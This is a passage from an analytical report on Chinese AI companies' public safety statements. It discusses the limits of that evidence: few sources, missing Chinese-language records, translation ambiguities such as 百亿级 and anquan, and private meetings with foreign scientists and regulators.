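The comparison depends on very few statements. Most of what is known about Zhipu comes from two men, and one new interview with Liang Wenfeng could change the conclusion about DeepSeek. Companies that sign and speak more also give critics more chances to find contradictions. This is partly why Zhipu looks inconsistent next to Tencent, which has made no statements that can be checked.

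Some domestic statements are probably missing from the record, because Chinese executives speak at company events, in livestreams and on social media, and much of this never becomes searchable text. The missing material is more likely to be in Chinese than in English, so companies appear to say less at home than they do. That would exaggerate the evidence that they tailor what they say to their audience.

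Translation can create differences or hide them. Tang described the interpretability budget as 百亿级, which gives only an order of magnitude, so translating it as "ten billion yuan" would make the promise firmer than it was. The double meaning of *anquan*, and Zhang's use of "trustworthy", can also lead foreign readers to see agreement that isn't there.

The most important conversations may also be private. Chinese executives have met foreign scientists in closed meetings, and companies show regulators their models before launch. An executive might be much franker about loss of control with Yoshua Bengio than with the press, but just as frank with an official at the Cyberspace Administration. The lab leaders whom Graylin and his colleagues met in Shanghai are unnamed, so no one can compare what they said there with what they say in public.
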